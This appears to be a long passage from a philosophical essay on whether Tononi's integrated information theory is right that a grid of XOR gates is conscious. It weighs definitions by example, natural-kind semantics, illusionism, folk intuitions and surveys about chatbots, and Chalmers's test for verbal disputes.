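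We could combine the lists, keeping both the rocks and the multiplication. But Schwitzgebel adds a rule with panpsychism in mind. If one of the negative examples turns out to be conscious, we can keep the concept and take consciousness to be the feature that the positive examples have and that we wrongly thought the negative ones lacked. Under this rule, adding walls to the list doesn't count against Tononi's theory, because a good enough theory could remove them. Aaronson needs the negative examples to be part of what the word means, so that no theory can overturn them.

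Schwitzgebel has softened some of his own negative examples. In 2016 he wrote that you don't see a briefly flashed picture, and that we normally think dreamless sleep involves no experience. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), he wrote only that you "may" have no experience of the picture and that dreamless sleep "possibly" involves none. He had become less sure about these two cases, but it would be odd to say that he had changed what he meant by "consciousness".

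### Water, gold and red glass

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a word can survive corrections like these. On their account, people point at samples and use a word for whatever kind of stuff the samples are, without needing to know what kind that is. Chemists later discover that the samples of water are H2O, and this determines what else is water, whatever people believed before.

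Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. He argued that this liquid isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when nobody on either planet could have told the difference.

Even the most familiar properties of a substance can turn out not to belong to it. Kripke said we might discover that gold isn't yellow, and that something odd about the air near gold mines had caused an optical illusion. Appearances also mislead in actual cases, since iron pyrite looks like gold and tiny particles of gold can colour glass ruby red. Someone who pointed at a goblet made of this red glass as a clear example of something without gold in it would be wrong about the goblet, but would still mean gold by "gold".

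On this account, the positive samples determine what the word refers to, and negative examples are just predictions. Kripke required only that almost all of the positive samples be of the same kind, so a few pieces of pyrite in the original pile would not change what "gold" refers to.

This suits Tononi well. If the experiences we point to are all integrated cause-effect structures, and this is what makes them experiences, then the grid, like the red goblet, has something people were sure it lacked.

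Tononi's candidate for the role that H2O plays for water is therefore the cause-effect structure, and other theories have their own candidates. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel allows that we may one day redefine "consciousness" in theoretical terms, but only after everyone has settled on a theory, as happened with water. Chemists could settle theirs by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, burning the hydrogen to get water back, and repeating the experiment with water from any river, but nobody can take an experience apart and put it back together in this way.

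Kripke pointed out a deeper difference between pain and water. XYZ looks and tastes just like water but isn't water, whereas anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain. Suppose a visitor from another planet is in agony but has nothing resembling our nerves. If "pain" worked like "water", we would have to draw the absurd conclusion that the visitor wasn't in pain, because the process in its body is of a different kind from the one in ours. A hidden nature can be to pain what H2O is to water only if it is the feeling itself, and not just something that accompanies the feeling in humans.

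Kripke doubted that any physical state could be the feeling itself. Many materialists reply that some physical state is, even though it doesn't seem so to us. Whoever is right, this makes it harder to settle whether the grid is conscious than whether the goblet contains gold. Finding gold atoms in the glass settles the question about the goblet. But you could measure the grid's entire cause-effect structure and still ask whether there is anything it is like to be the grid, unless you had already accepted that the structure and the experience are the same thing.

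### What if the samples are like jade?

Samples don't always turn out to share one nature. Jade, for example, is two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look much alike and serve carvers for the same purposes. The chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that they have different compositions, and people went on calling both jade. Kripke thought that if samples of gold had turned out like this, we might have said there were two kinds of gold or stopped using the word "gold".

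Pain, seeing and silent thought may likewise feel as if they belong together but have different natures. Schwitzgebel also considers whether consciousness might be a mixture, as air turned out to be.

The grid could be conscious if consciousness is like jade, but not if it is like air. A stone is jade if it has either of the two compositions. If seeing has one nature and pain another, and the grid has the first, then the grid is conscious in one of the ways we are. That would fit Haun and Tononi's account of grids, which concerned only the experience of space. Air, however, is a mixture, mostly of nitrogen and oxygen, so pure nitrogen isn't air. If consciousness is a mixture of integration, access to information and self-representation, a grid that has only integration isn't conscious.

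The samples might also have nothing in common except their effect on us. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, illustrates this with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid triangle that couldn't exist. People can build objects that look like the triangle from one angle but are plainly something different from any other. These objects don't need to have much else in common. Frankish suggests that our concepts of experience may pick out similarly mixed collections of physical states, which we group together only because they all trigger the same concept.

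### Too thin or too rich

The philosopher Keith Frankish is the best-known defender of illusionism. Illusionists accept that people see, hurt and dream, but deny that these states have the special "phenomenal" qualities that introspection seems to reveal. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish approved in September 2025, describes consciousness as "real but not what it seems". Many people find this absurd because it seems impossible to be wrong about whether you are in pain. Beghetto (2023) argues in *The Realist Dilemma* that illusionism is harder to refute than most of its opponents suppose.

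Schwitzgebel wrote his 2016 paper to answer a dilemma that Frankish had posed for anyone who believes in phenomenal consciousness. If you define it richly, as something private, indescribable and beyond physics, it probably doesn't exist, but if you define it thinly, illusionists don't deny it. Schwitzgebel replied that his definition requires none of the rich features, and that his best guess is that none of them is true of experiences in general. He also thought his concept wasn't too thin, because it still lets us wonder how experience could arise from matter and whether snails have it.

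Frankish welcomed the definition and thought that Schwitzgebel had found an important everyday category, "the very one that should be our focus in theorizing about consciousness". But he said that it hadn't escaped the dilemma, because it is so innocent that an illusionist can accept it too. On his account, the positive examples may well share a feature, namely having properties that we can detect by introspection and that dispose us to judge that the states are phenomenal.

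Schwitzgebel replied to a very similar proposal. If being conscious just means being disposed to make such judgments, then a snail isn't conscious, since it presumably makes no judgments about its experiences, and there is nothing left to wonder about. This reply works against anyone who offers the disposition as a definition. But Frankish offers it as a theory of what the examples have in common, and Schwitzgebel allows for surprising theories. We can wonder whether the snail is conscious and later learn that it isn't, just as we can wonder where the curve crosses the axis.

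Schwitzgebel's better reply, in a 2020 post, is that anyone who agrees that the examples exist and share a certain obvious and important property already accepts consciousness in the sense he intended. Frankish agrees that the examples exist and might agree that they share something. But he could say that the obvious property is the phenomenal one, which is an illusion, and that the property they really share isn't obvious. Schwitzgebel's definition therefore works only if the examples share a property that is both obvious and real.

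François Kammerer, another illusionist, makes a similar objection in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025). He says that a loaded definition of consciousness and an innocent one both pose a problem for illusionists, and he advises them to confront the innocent one directly. In his view, a supposedly innocent definition leaves us with a concept that is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". "Witch" was a word of this kind, since it implied magical powers even when people taught it just by pointing.

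In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel answers an earlier version of this argument, which compares "consciousness" to "ghost". You can't remove the immaterial part from the idea of a ghost and still have a ghost. He thinks "consciousness" is more like "pink". You can teach someone the word by pointing to a pink shirt and cherry blossom, with red and orange things for contrast. The learner can then be sure that pink things exist without having a view on what colour is. He says psychologists could test whether his examples lead people to a single obvious category.

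Another test is to ask what we would say if a physical explanation of experience turned out to be right. If "consciousness" is like "ghost", we should conclude that nobody has ever been conscious, whereas if it is like "pink", we should conclude that we have found out what consciousness is. The second seems much more natural, and most people would surely go on saying that their teeth hurt. Frankish would too, since he accepts that there are toothaches and denies only that they have phenomenal qualities. Kammerer could reply that keeping the word doesn't prove we have kept the concept. He warns illusionists against redefining their terms to call themselves realists. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and definitions of phenomenal consciousness*, concludes that the two sides use the term in different senses, and that we can reasonably doubt whether it applies to anything in one sense but not in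 the other.

Schwitzgebel still defines consciousness by example in *AI and Consciousness*, though more briefly than he did in 2016. His positive examples include the sting when you pinch the back of your hand and whatever goes through your mind when you imagine escorting a peacock across the country. His negative examples are now all mental, such as the processes that adjust your face when you meet a friendly stranger. He still thinks that shared examples can be enough to start a science, and that the main difficulty is finding good ways to study consciousness, not defining it.

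Illusionists have their own reason to doubt that the grid is conscious. If the examples have in common that we can introspect them and are disposed to judge them phenomenal, the grid lacks this feature, because a grid of identical gates doesn't introspect or judge anything. McQueen (2018), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, nevertheless tries to combine illusionism with Tononi's theory, partly because he thinks the prediction about grids makes the hard problem worse. Such a theory has to explain why we seem to ourselves to have phenomenal qualities, and it is hard to see how a uniform grid could seem to itself to have anything.

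## Do intuitions about cases count as evidence, and do people share them?

You can accept that Tononi means what everyone else means by "consciousness" and still think he is wrong about the grid because the grid doesn't seem conscious. How much that intuition counts against his theory depends on what the theory is for. In his first comment on Aaronson's original post, Chalmers pointed out that the Pretty-Hard Problem treated several problems as one.

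A theory might aim to match our intuitions about which systems are conscious, or it might aim to be correct. It might also aim only to sort systems into conscious and unconscious, or to give the particular conscious states that each of them has. Combining these choices gives four versions of the problem, which look like this for a dog:

| | Is the system conscious? | Which conscious states does it have? |
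|---|---|---|
| Match our intuitions | Do people think that dogs have experiences? | Do people think that a dog hiding from fireworks is afraid? |
| Be correct | Do dogs have experiences? | What, if anything, does the dog feel as it hides? |

Chalmers cared most about the question at the bottom right. A theory that answered it would take any physical system and give its state of consciousness, which might be none at all. People who think experience is something beyond the physical could treat the theory as a law of nature, and materialists could treat it as an account of what experience is. By this standard Φ is only part of an answer, because it is a single number. A system that only sees could have the same Φ as one that only hears. (Haun and Tononi's later work on how space feels is an attempt at the rest.)

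Chalmers thought we care about intuitions only "as a potential guide to the facts". Another commenter, Alex Mennen, doubted that there were any such facts. He argued that a theory can be correct only if "consciousness" refers to something definite, as it would if God had given souls to some systems and not to others. He proposed an intermediate version of the problem, in which the theory should predict the intuitions we would have about a system if we understood it in detail and had thought hard enough about what we mean by consciousness.

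This improves on first impressions. Someone who takes a waxwork for a person will change their mind when they look inside, and a theory shouldn't have to match the original mistake. But it doesn't help much with the grid, which is so simple that everyone in the dispute already understands it. Aaronson and Tononi have both thought about it at length and still disagree. Unless more reflection would lead them to agree, Mennen's version of the problem has no single answer for the grid.

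Aaronson agreed with Mennen that the key question was whether a theory whose results seem absurd could "still be verifiably correct", and how anyone would verify it. A commenter, Luca Turin, imagined a meter with a consciousness sensor on the end of a probe. He asked whether the needle would move before the probe touched your head or only once it had entered your brain, and whether it would move if you stuck the probe in your arm. Nobody has such a meter, and if somebody built one, we wouldn't know which reading should count as no consciousness.

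### What did Copernicus have to explain?

In reply to the appeal to common sense, Tononi said that science has proved it wrong before. For thousands of years, people found it obvious that the Sun goes around the Earth. He argued that a theory of consciousness should likewise fit the facts, whatever people find obvious.

Aaronson replied by asking what the observable facts about consciousness are. He had already argued, under his first post, that even relativity and quantum mechanics had to give the familiar results in familiar conditions. Relativity does so because its effects are tiny at everyday speeds. On an eight-hour flight, the plane's speed makes your watch lose about ten billionths of a second, which is too little for anyone to have noticed.

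Copernicus's theory had to explain why the Sun appears to rise in the east and set in the west, and it did, because the Sun would look that way from a turning Earth. He rejected the conclusion people had drawn from this appearance, that the Sun moves around the Earth. Similarly, it seems that a theory of consciousness has to account for our own experience, such as a toothache or the look of a wall, but the belief that the wall feels nothing is a conclusion, like the belief that the Sun moves around us.

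But Copernicus could also explain why people had been wrong. Tononi can offer a similar explanation, since a grid with experiences would look exactly like a grid without them. However, this explanation would work equally well for anything that can't talk. Someone who claimed that potato chips were conscious could use it to explain away our doubts. So it shows that our intuition about the grid could be mistaken, but gives us no reason to think it is.

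Chalmers thought it wasn't clear that our intuitions about other systems should carry more weight than the intuition that the Earth is flat. We have plenty of evidence against a flat Earth and very little about grids, so intuition may count for relatively more with grids, but he added that it is still "just as likely to be wrong". He proposed looking for the simplest precise theory that predicts all the clear data we have, especially data from our own experience. If that theory made strange predictions about grids or particles, we would have good reason to accept them.

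He didn't think integrated information theory had got that far. To test it properly, someone would have to measure the complete state of a person's brain, calculate the experience the theory predicts and compare it with the person's actual experience.

Aaronson was closer to this position than he sometimes sounded. In his June follow-up, he discussed the theory's implication that one of two systems that behave identically might have experiences while the other has none, just because their parts are connected differently. He found this bizarre, though less so than the conscious grid. But he wrote that he could "suck up and accept" it if the theory's successes elsewhere forced him to. He didn't think there had been any such successes.

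### Is a patient without a cerebellum evidence?

Tononi thought a theory of consciousness should first be tested on whether it explains what neuroscientists already agree on. They agree that consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep and in certain epileptic seizures, and returns in dreams. They also agree that it depends on the cerebral cortex and hardly at all on the cerebellum. Tononi argued that integrated information theory explains the cerebellum's minor role, because the basic modules of the cerebellum have no sideways connections to one another, which makes it bad at integrating information.

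Aaronson replied by asking how Tononi knew that the cerebellum wasn't conscious. Perhaps it has experiences as rich as the cortex's, and a surgeon who removes it ends them without the patient knowing. Perhaps dreamless sleep is full of experiences that nobody remembers. These ideas are implausible, but Tononi had just told Aaronson not to rely on plausibility when judging the grid. Aaronson argued that Tononi couldn't count the cerebellum's apparent lack of experience in favour of his theory while refusing to count the grid's against it.

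He said he would be "a million times more inclined" to believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious grid of XOR gates. He could imagine neuroscientists discovering some hidden intelligence in the cerebellum, but not in the grid.

A commenter called Matt thought this missed Tononi's point. We know that the cerebellum contributes little to *our* consciousness, the kind we can describe in words. Integrated information theory is supposed to identify which parts of the brain belong to a conscious system, so we can check it against that knowledge. Whether the cerebellum also has a separate consciousness that it cannot express is a different question.

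Aaronson answered that he had noticed Tononi's careful wording, but it made no difference. He argued that the cerebellum's low Φ, if it is low, supports the theory only if we can go from "this isn't where our consciousness is" to "there is probably no consciousness here". If we can take that step, he thought, the enormous Φ of a grid must be at least suggestive evidence against the theory.

Koch later repeated Matt's point, noting that people who lose their cerebellum may walk unsteadily or speak in a disorganised way, but don't report losing any of their experience. Another commenter, Pete, accused Koch of relying on the ordinary idea of consciousness for the cerebellum and rejecting it for the grid: "You want to have your consciousness and eat it too." Aaronson said this was exactly what he had wanted to say. He later added that his skin isn't important for his consciousness either, even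 if its cells form a two-dimensional lattice and communicate with their neighbours. He thought neuroscience textbooks leave this out only because it's too obvious to mention.

Koch and Matt seem to be right about the patients. Someone who has lost their cerebellum can tell you whether the world still looks and sounds the way it did. When they say it does, they are describing their own experience, and you don't need any intuition about cerebellums to believe them. Every theory of consciousness relies on reports like these, but we have none for the grid.

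The skin example combines two claims. The first is that your skin isn't part of what makes you conscious of this sentence, which we know much as we know that the cerebellum isn't. The second is that your skin has no experience of its own, which we believe for the same sort of reason we believe the grid has none. Tononi can accept the first claim and leave the second open without changing his standards.

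However, this makes the evidence weaker than Tononi suggested. The patients show that the cerebellum lies outside the system that produces verbal reports, which is consistent with any theory that puts consciousness in the cortex. They don't show that a low Φ means no experience, let alone that a high Φ is enough for experience in something that has never been part of a person.

Dreamless sleep is a less certain case, because people can report on it only afterwards, from memory. A commenter called fred described someone close to him who survived a massive heart attack but remembered nothing of the two weeks before it, including his best friend's wedding, which he had attended. If we relied on his memory alone, we would conclude that he had been unconscious at the wedding. Matt thought that even a rough understanding of the brain activity that accompanies experience would tell us whether sleepers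 have experiences they forget. He may be right, but researchers identified this activity partly by asking people what they had experienced.

The difference between the patients and the grid also explains a smaller disagreement over the word "prediction". Koch presented his forward-only zombie network as a prediction of the theory. Aaronson preferred to call it an "implication", because nobody could test it even in principle and he saw no way to judge it except by our prior intuitions. By that standard, the theory makes a prediction about what patients will report but only has an implication about grids.

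### Common knowledge

Another reason Aaronson relied on clear cases was his low opinion of introspection. He thought that talking to a silent rock produces *common knowledge* but staring at a blank wall doesn't. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Aaronson also worried about pretence. If someone falsely claims to see a waveform on an oscilloscope, others can catch them out by asking what it is doing now, but there is no such follow-up question about a meditative insight. He accepted that people get ordinary observations wrong too, citing the astronomer Percival Lowell, who saw canals on Mars that others couldn't see.

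Chalmers replied that scientists also rely mostly on reports and repeated experiments, and he thought introspection could support general principles in the same way. We accept a principle about a visual illusion if most people who try the illusion on themselves get the same result, and otherwise we reject or qualify it. He suspected that such data had already refuted most existing theories of consciousness.

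Tononi and his colleagues later defended introspection on similar lines in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021). They accept that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools for studying consciousness, but they consider it a fallacy to assume that objective properties are the only ones science can or should explain objectively.

Chalmers and Tononi have the stronger argument about simple experiences. In a well-known illusion, a line with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than an equal line with arrowheads pointing inwards. You can ask people repeatedly to adjust one line until the two look the same length. Someone who was only pretending to see the illusion would struggle to produce settings like everyone else's, so this task provides a check similar to the follow-up question about the waveform.

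The blank wall case is different because it relies on an inference, not because introspection has failed. The inference goes from how a wall looks to what a separate grid experiences, and anyone can examine it without reaching a special state of mind.

Aaronson's standard also creates a problem for his own side, because watching the rock together gives us only what he calls a "powerful shared intuition" that it isn't conscious. If the intuition is supposed to count because people share it, it matters whether people's intuitions about consciousness agree, and whether any theory could satisfy all of them.

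### Does every theory offend common sense?

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that something crazy must be true about the mind, a view he calls "crazyism". He counts a view as bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put this belief into words. A bizarre view is also crazy if the evidence doesn't compel us to believe it. If he is right, no complete and correct theory of the mind could fit all of common sense.

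He can't find a single detailed account of the mind in the history of philosophy that respects common sense throughout. He thinks this is because common sense contradicts itself about the mind, so a consistent theory has to reject some part of it.

Materialists, for example, have to choose between several odd views about pain. If pain is a particular state of the brain, a Martian with a hydraulic nervous system couldn't feel pain, even if it screamed. If pain is whatever plays a certain role between injury and behaviour, a contraption of beer cans and windmills could be in pain. Lewis tried to avoid both results by making pain depend on what is normal for a creature's own population. But then two screaming creatures could be identical down to the last molecule, and only one of them would be in pain. His view also allows what Schwitzgebel calls a strange form of anaesthesia, in which you relieve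 someone's pain by killing enough other members of their species to change what is normal.

The alternatives to materialism also conflict with common sense. Dualists believe in immaterial souls and have to decide which beings have them. Descartes denied that animals have any sensory experience, and his opponents pictured him throwing a cat out of a window while insisting that it was only a machine. Thomas Reid, who defended common sense, attributed immaterial souls to vegetables. Idealists deny that there is a material world. A philosopher who dismisses the whole debate as meaningless has to say that there is no sensible question about whether some part of us could survive death, which also strikes most people as bizarre.

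The other half of crazyism is that we can't tell which of the bizarre views is true. Schwitzgebel says there is no "conscious-ometer", and that equally capable experts disagree. He asks readers to imagine defending their favourite theory for six hours against Chalmers, Dennett, Kripke and Ned Block, along with Kant, Hume and Aristotle, brought up to date. He suggests that readers who don't expect to win should perhaps be less confident in their theory.

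In 2015, the journalist Oliver Burkeman brought crazyism into the debate over integrated information theory, in one of the responses that Scientific American published after a workshop on the theory. He understood crazyism as the view that any correct theory of consciousness will sound totally ridiculous. If that is right, sounding ridiculous isn't enough to refute a theory of consciousness.

Aaronson could reply that he only asked a theory to satisfy intuitions about clear cases, and that Martians and beer cans aren't clear cases. But one of his clear cases was a room full of people, which he took to have no consciousness beyond that of the individuals. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists will have trouble here, because if rabbits and intelligent aliens with strangely arranged bodies are conscious, it is hard to find a principle that excludes every possible group of people. The United States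 gathers and stores information, responds to threats and monitors its own condition, with more sophistication than a rabbit. Schwitzgebel doesn't conclude that it is conscious, but he leaves the possibility open. A theory might therefore have to give up one of Aaronson's clear cases to keep another.

Crazyism does little to support Tononi's view either. The claim that the true theory will sound ridiculous doesn't imply that a theory that sounds ridiculous is likely to be true. Schwitzgebel insists that some views deserve almost no credence, such as the view that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes, beginning on their eighteenth birthday. He also thinks we should start from common sense and depart from it only with sufficient reason. On this view, it is reasonable to take seriously the possibility that the grid is conscious, but not to believe it on the present evidence.

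### What people say about robots, companies and God

Chalmers told Aaronson that psychologists could find out which systems *seem* conscious by asking people. He had in mind researchers including Joshua Knobe, Jesse Prinz, Justin Sytsma and Daniel Wegner. Their results support common sense less than one might expect.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an analysis of 2,399 completed online surveys. Participants compared thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, a robot and God. They judged, for instance, whether a five-year-old girl was more or less capable of feeling pain than a chimpanzee. The surveys covered eighteen mental capacities, and the answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while agency covered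 self-control, memory, planning and thought. The robot scored very low on experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

People seem to treat intelligence and the ability to feel as quite different things, as Nagel and Chalmers do. If they consistently inferred consciousness from intelligence, they should have given God the highest score for experience, and they did not.

Knobe and Prinz reported in 2008 that people make a similar distinction for companies. Their participants rated how natural sentences sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants found it natural to say that a corporation wanted or intended something. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored above 5, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored only about 2. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to attribute thoughts to a group but not experiences. However, only the higher-rated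 sentence includes what the company is upset about, which could account for some of the difference. Adam Arico found in 2010 that the gap shrank when he gave both kinds of sentence more context.

Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked whether ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of experience at all. In their 2010 study, participants read about a simple robot that picked out a red box or received an electric shock. Philosophers tended to deny both that the robot saw red and that it felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but deny that it felt pain. In a further study, people were more willing to say that the robot had smelled isoamyl acetate, a chemical whose smell few of them would have known by name, than that it had smelled vomit. Sytsma and Machery suggested that most people classify mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, and don't group seeing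 red and feeling pain together as states that there is something it is like to undergo.

If they are right, Aaronson can't appeal to the common-sense verdict that there is nothing it is like to be a wall, because people ordinarily haven't considered the question in those terms. But a simpler explanation is that people who said the robot saw the colour meant only that it detected it, as we do when we say that an automatic door sees us coming. When Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols later let people answer that the robot had merely detected the colour, far fewer said that it saw it.

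There is also evidence that many people understand the philosophers' distinction. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* reports a study in which online participants read about a humanoid that either was or wasn't conscious. Of the 94 who read about the unconscious one, 68 found it conceivable, which suggests they could separate having experiences from looking and acting like a person. They also thought it lacked free will, whereas those who read about the conscious one thought it had free will. Still, about a quarter of the group didn't find the unconscious humanoid conceivable, and the rest were given the distinction in the story and didn't have to draw it themselves.

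### Do intuitions vary between cultures?

The commenter McKenty told Aaronson that intuitions about consciousness look even less reliable if you compare cultures. He wrote that people in many Buddhist societies take it for granted that all living things are conscious, and that nearly all pre-industrial societies attributed consciousness to a soul or spirit that could enter and animate physical things. This oversimplifies a little, since Buddhists have disagreed for centuries about whether plants are conscious. But people with just as much access to their own experience as Aaronson have certainly reached very different conclusions about what else is conscious.

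In 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that students in Hong Kong were more willing than students in the United States to attribute experiences to groups. They concluded that culture partly produces the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group, and that philosophers shouldn't rely on this intuition to refute theories of mind. Aaronson expressed the same intuition about the room full of people.

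A larger 2021 study by Kara Weisman and colleagues found more agreement. They asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five places, people who thought that something had one bodily sensation tended to think that it had others, and abilities such as remembering and thinking formed a separate group. Cultures differed more on emotions, which some grouped with the body, some with the mind, and some in a third category.

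People in very different places therefore seem to divide up mental life in roughly the same way, but they may still disagree about which things have which parts of it.

### Sixty-seven per cent of people

Chatbots have given researchers a case that people encounter every day and that is unlike any on the traditional lists. People's answers about them depend a great deal on how researchers ask the question.

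In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, about one in five US adults said that some AI was already sentient. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100, and 67% attributed at least some possibility of experience to it. The University of Waterloo announced the study with a headline that most people say AI is conscious, but the 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a later study with a similar scale, labelled 1 as "clearly does not have conscious experiences". Someone who answers 5 on such a scale has only declined to say that the AI clearly lacks conscious experiences.

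Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point ..." and included seeing and feeling pain among the examples. The median estimate of the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the AI researchers.

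This contradiction is smaller than it seems. A median of 5% means at least half the public gave a probability of 5% or more, so most of them also saw some possibility. The averages, 16% and 12%, were well above the medians because a minority in each group gave much higher numbers. Both groups thought it more likely than not that some AI would have experiences by 2100.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do at a human level without experiences, which comes close to Aaronson's idea of apparent consciousness. Most of the public thought that an AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The AI researchers were more sceptical, and no majority of them thought that any ability on the list required experience. The two groups therefore disagree about which behaviour is good evidence of consciousness.

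How a chatbot talks also affects whether people think it is conscious. According to a 2026 review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people are more inclined to see a chatbot as conscious if it expresses emotion, refers to its own past or says things like "I might be wrong". *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same feature of a conversation made some people more likely to attribute consciousness and others less likely. The respondents therefore disagreed about what counts as a sign of consciousness, as well as about which systems have it.

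### Can a survey show what "conscious" means?

Surveys can at least test whether there is a common-sense answer about a particular case. They suggest that there is one for healthy adults and dogs but not for chatbots, and that answers about groups depend on who is asked. None of these surveys included a grid of XOR gates. None included rocks either, presumably because the researchers expected almost everyone to give the same answer.

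Even if 99% of people said that the grid wasn't conscious, this would show only that the intuition is common, not that it is part of the word's meaning. Most people would also say that a pigeon isn't a dinosaur, yet zoologists classify birds as dinosaurs, and it would be odd to reply that they must mean something else by "dinosaur".

Agreement would also be poor evidence about the grid unless people had some way of telling whether it is conscious. They have a way of telling with other people, who resemble them and can describe what they feel. Tononi and Koch (2015) note that we become less confident about infants, patients with severe brain damage, and animals less and less like us. The grid doesn't resemble us and can't describe what it feels, if anything, and asking more people wouldn't make up for that.

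Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two people are given the same definition, and one rates ChatGPT's experience at 1 while the other rates it at 80. They may understand the question in the same way and disagree about ChatGPT, which would fit Chalmers's view that people can share the word while applying it very differently. Or the second person may have skipped the definition and rated how clever ChatGPT seemed, in which case they haven't disagreed about experience.

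To find out what people mean by "conscious", researchers would have to ask them what they would say if they turned out to be wrong about which things are conscious. They could describe a future in which scientists have a theory that predicts every detail of human experience and also implies that certain walls are conscious. Participants could then choose between saying that some walls had been conscious all along and saying that the scientists had started using the word for something else. Tononi would presumably choose the first answer and Aaronson the second. It isn't obvious which would be more popular.

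## Is the disagreement only about a word?

Aaronson's offer to give each side its own term makes sense if the two sides agree about the grid and differ only in the words they use. Philosophers call such a disagreement a verbal dispute. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this diagnosis is important because a verbal dispute should be declared over. Chalmers published a way to check for verbal disputes in 2011, three years before he joined the discussion on Aaronson's blog.

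### Taking the word away

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it. People can argue for a long time about whether he goes round the squirrel while agreeing about exactly where both of them went.

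Chalmers's test is to ban the contested word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word and still argue about whether he held the knife. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will probably find they agree about its size and orbit. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count this, because it affects the argument about Pluto only through the meaning of "planet".

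People arguing about what something is can use subscripts to check whether they disagree only about a word. Suppose one person says that freedom₁, the ability to do what you want, is freedom, and another says that freedom is freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices. They may also disagree about whether we can blame someone who has only freedom₁, which would be a real disagreement. If they agree about that and everything else, they disagree only about which of the two to call "freedom".

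Aaronson completes the first half of this procedure by introducing two terms. The second half is to ask what he and Tononi would still disagree about if they both used those terms.

Chalmers also recommends that we stop asking what something really is, decide what we want it to do, and look for whatever does that. We can apply this to Aaronson's example of continuity. The standard definition lets mathematicians prove that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere in between. A definition that made the floor function continuous would make this theorem false, since a function that climbs in steps can jump over zero. That is a reason to reject the definition, apart from its odd results for familiar examples. To judge Φ in the same way, we would have to agree on what we want a concept of consciousness to do, and Aaronson and Tononi don't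 agree on that.

### Two people and a grid

Suppose that Ines accepts integrated information theory and Sam rejects it. They are discussing an enormous grid of XOR gates, but neither may use the word "conscious". They agree on how the gates are connected and that the grid never does anything intelligent. They even agree on its Φ.

They then introduce subscripts. Something is conscious₁ if it has a large amount of integrated cause-effect structure, and conscious₂ if it behaves intelligently, roughly as people do. For the sake of argument, they agree about all of the following:

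| | Conscious₁ | Conscious₂ |
|---|---|---|
| An awake person | Yes | Yes |
| The grid | Yes | No |
| An ordinary computer simulating a person's brain | No | Yes |

Sam now says that there is nothing it is like to be the grid, and Ines says that there is. By Chalmers's rules, this only restates their earlier disagreement, because "there is something it is like to be it" is the usual explanation of "conscious", and anyone who bans a word should also ban its synonyms. So Sam and Ines also give up "experience", "feel" and "what it is like".

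Sam asks whether the grid is aware of empty space. If he means only that its gates affect one another in a pattern that matches the layout of space, they both think it is. If he means anything more, he is using another synonym. Ines asks whether it would be wrong to smash the grid. They may well disagree about this, but only because they already disagree about whether anything is going on for the grid. After a few more attempts, neither can think of anything else to say.

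If two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet couldn't state their disagreement without the word "planet", that would be good evidence that their dispute was verbal. But Chalmers points out that people might also be unable to state a disagreement because their language has no other words for it. In a language whose only predicate was "tall", people who were banned from using it couldn't say anything about anyone's height, though they could still disagree about it. He thinks a few concepts are so basic that English has no simpler terms for clarifying disputes about them. He calls these bedrock concepts, and his main examples are the moral "ought", existence and phenomenal consciousness. Two people might agree about everything else to do with a mouse and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

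Chalmers thinks we can make this move only rarely. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use, but not about whether it is a car, nobody should believe the one who claims that being a car is a further fact. Yet these two people would fall silent just as Ines and Sam did. Chalmers has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock, so he relies on other considerations, such as whether we can conceive of a creature physically like us that has no experience. He also can't conclusively answer someone who denies that any concept is more basic than the others and thinks we can explain "conscious" in terms of "see" just as well as the other way round.

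If "conscious" does express a bedrock concept, it is even harder to argue that Tononi must mean something else by it. One well-informed community might say that flies are conscious while another says that only humans are. Chalmers thinks it would be a mistake to assume that they use the word differently, even though that would be the charitable reading, since otherwise one community is badly wrong. As with the solipsist, people can share the concept and be wrong about most cases, because we don't get a bedrock concept from our beliefs about what it applies to.

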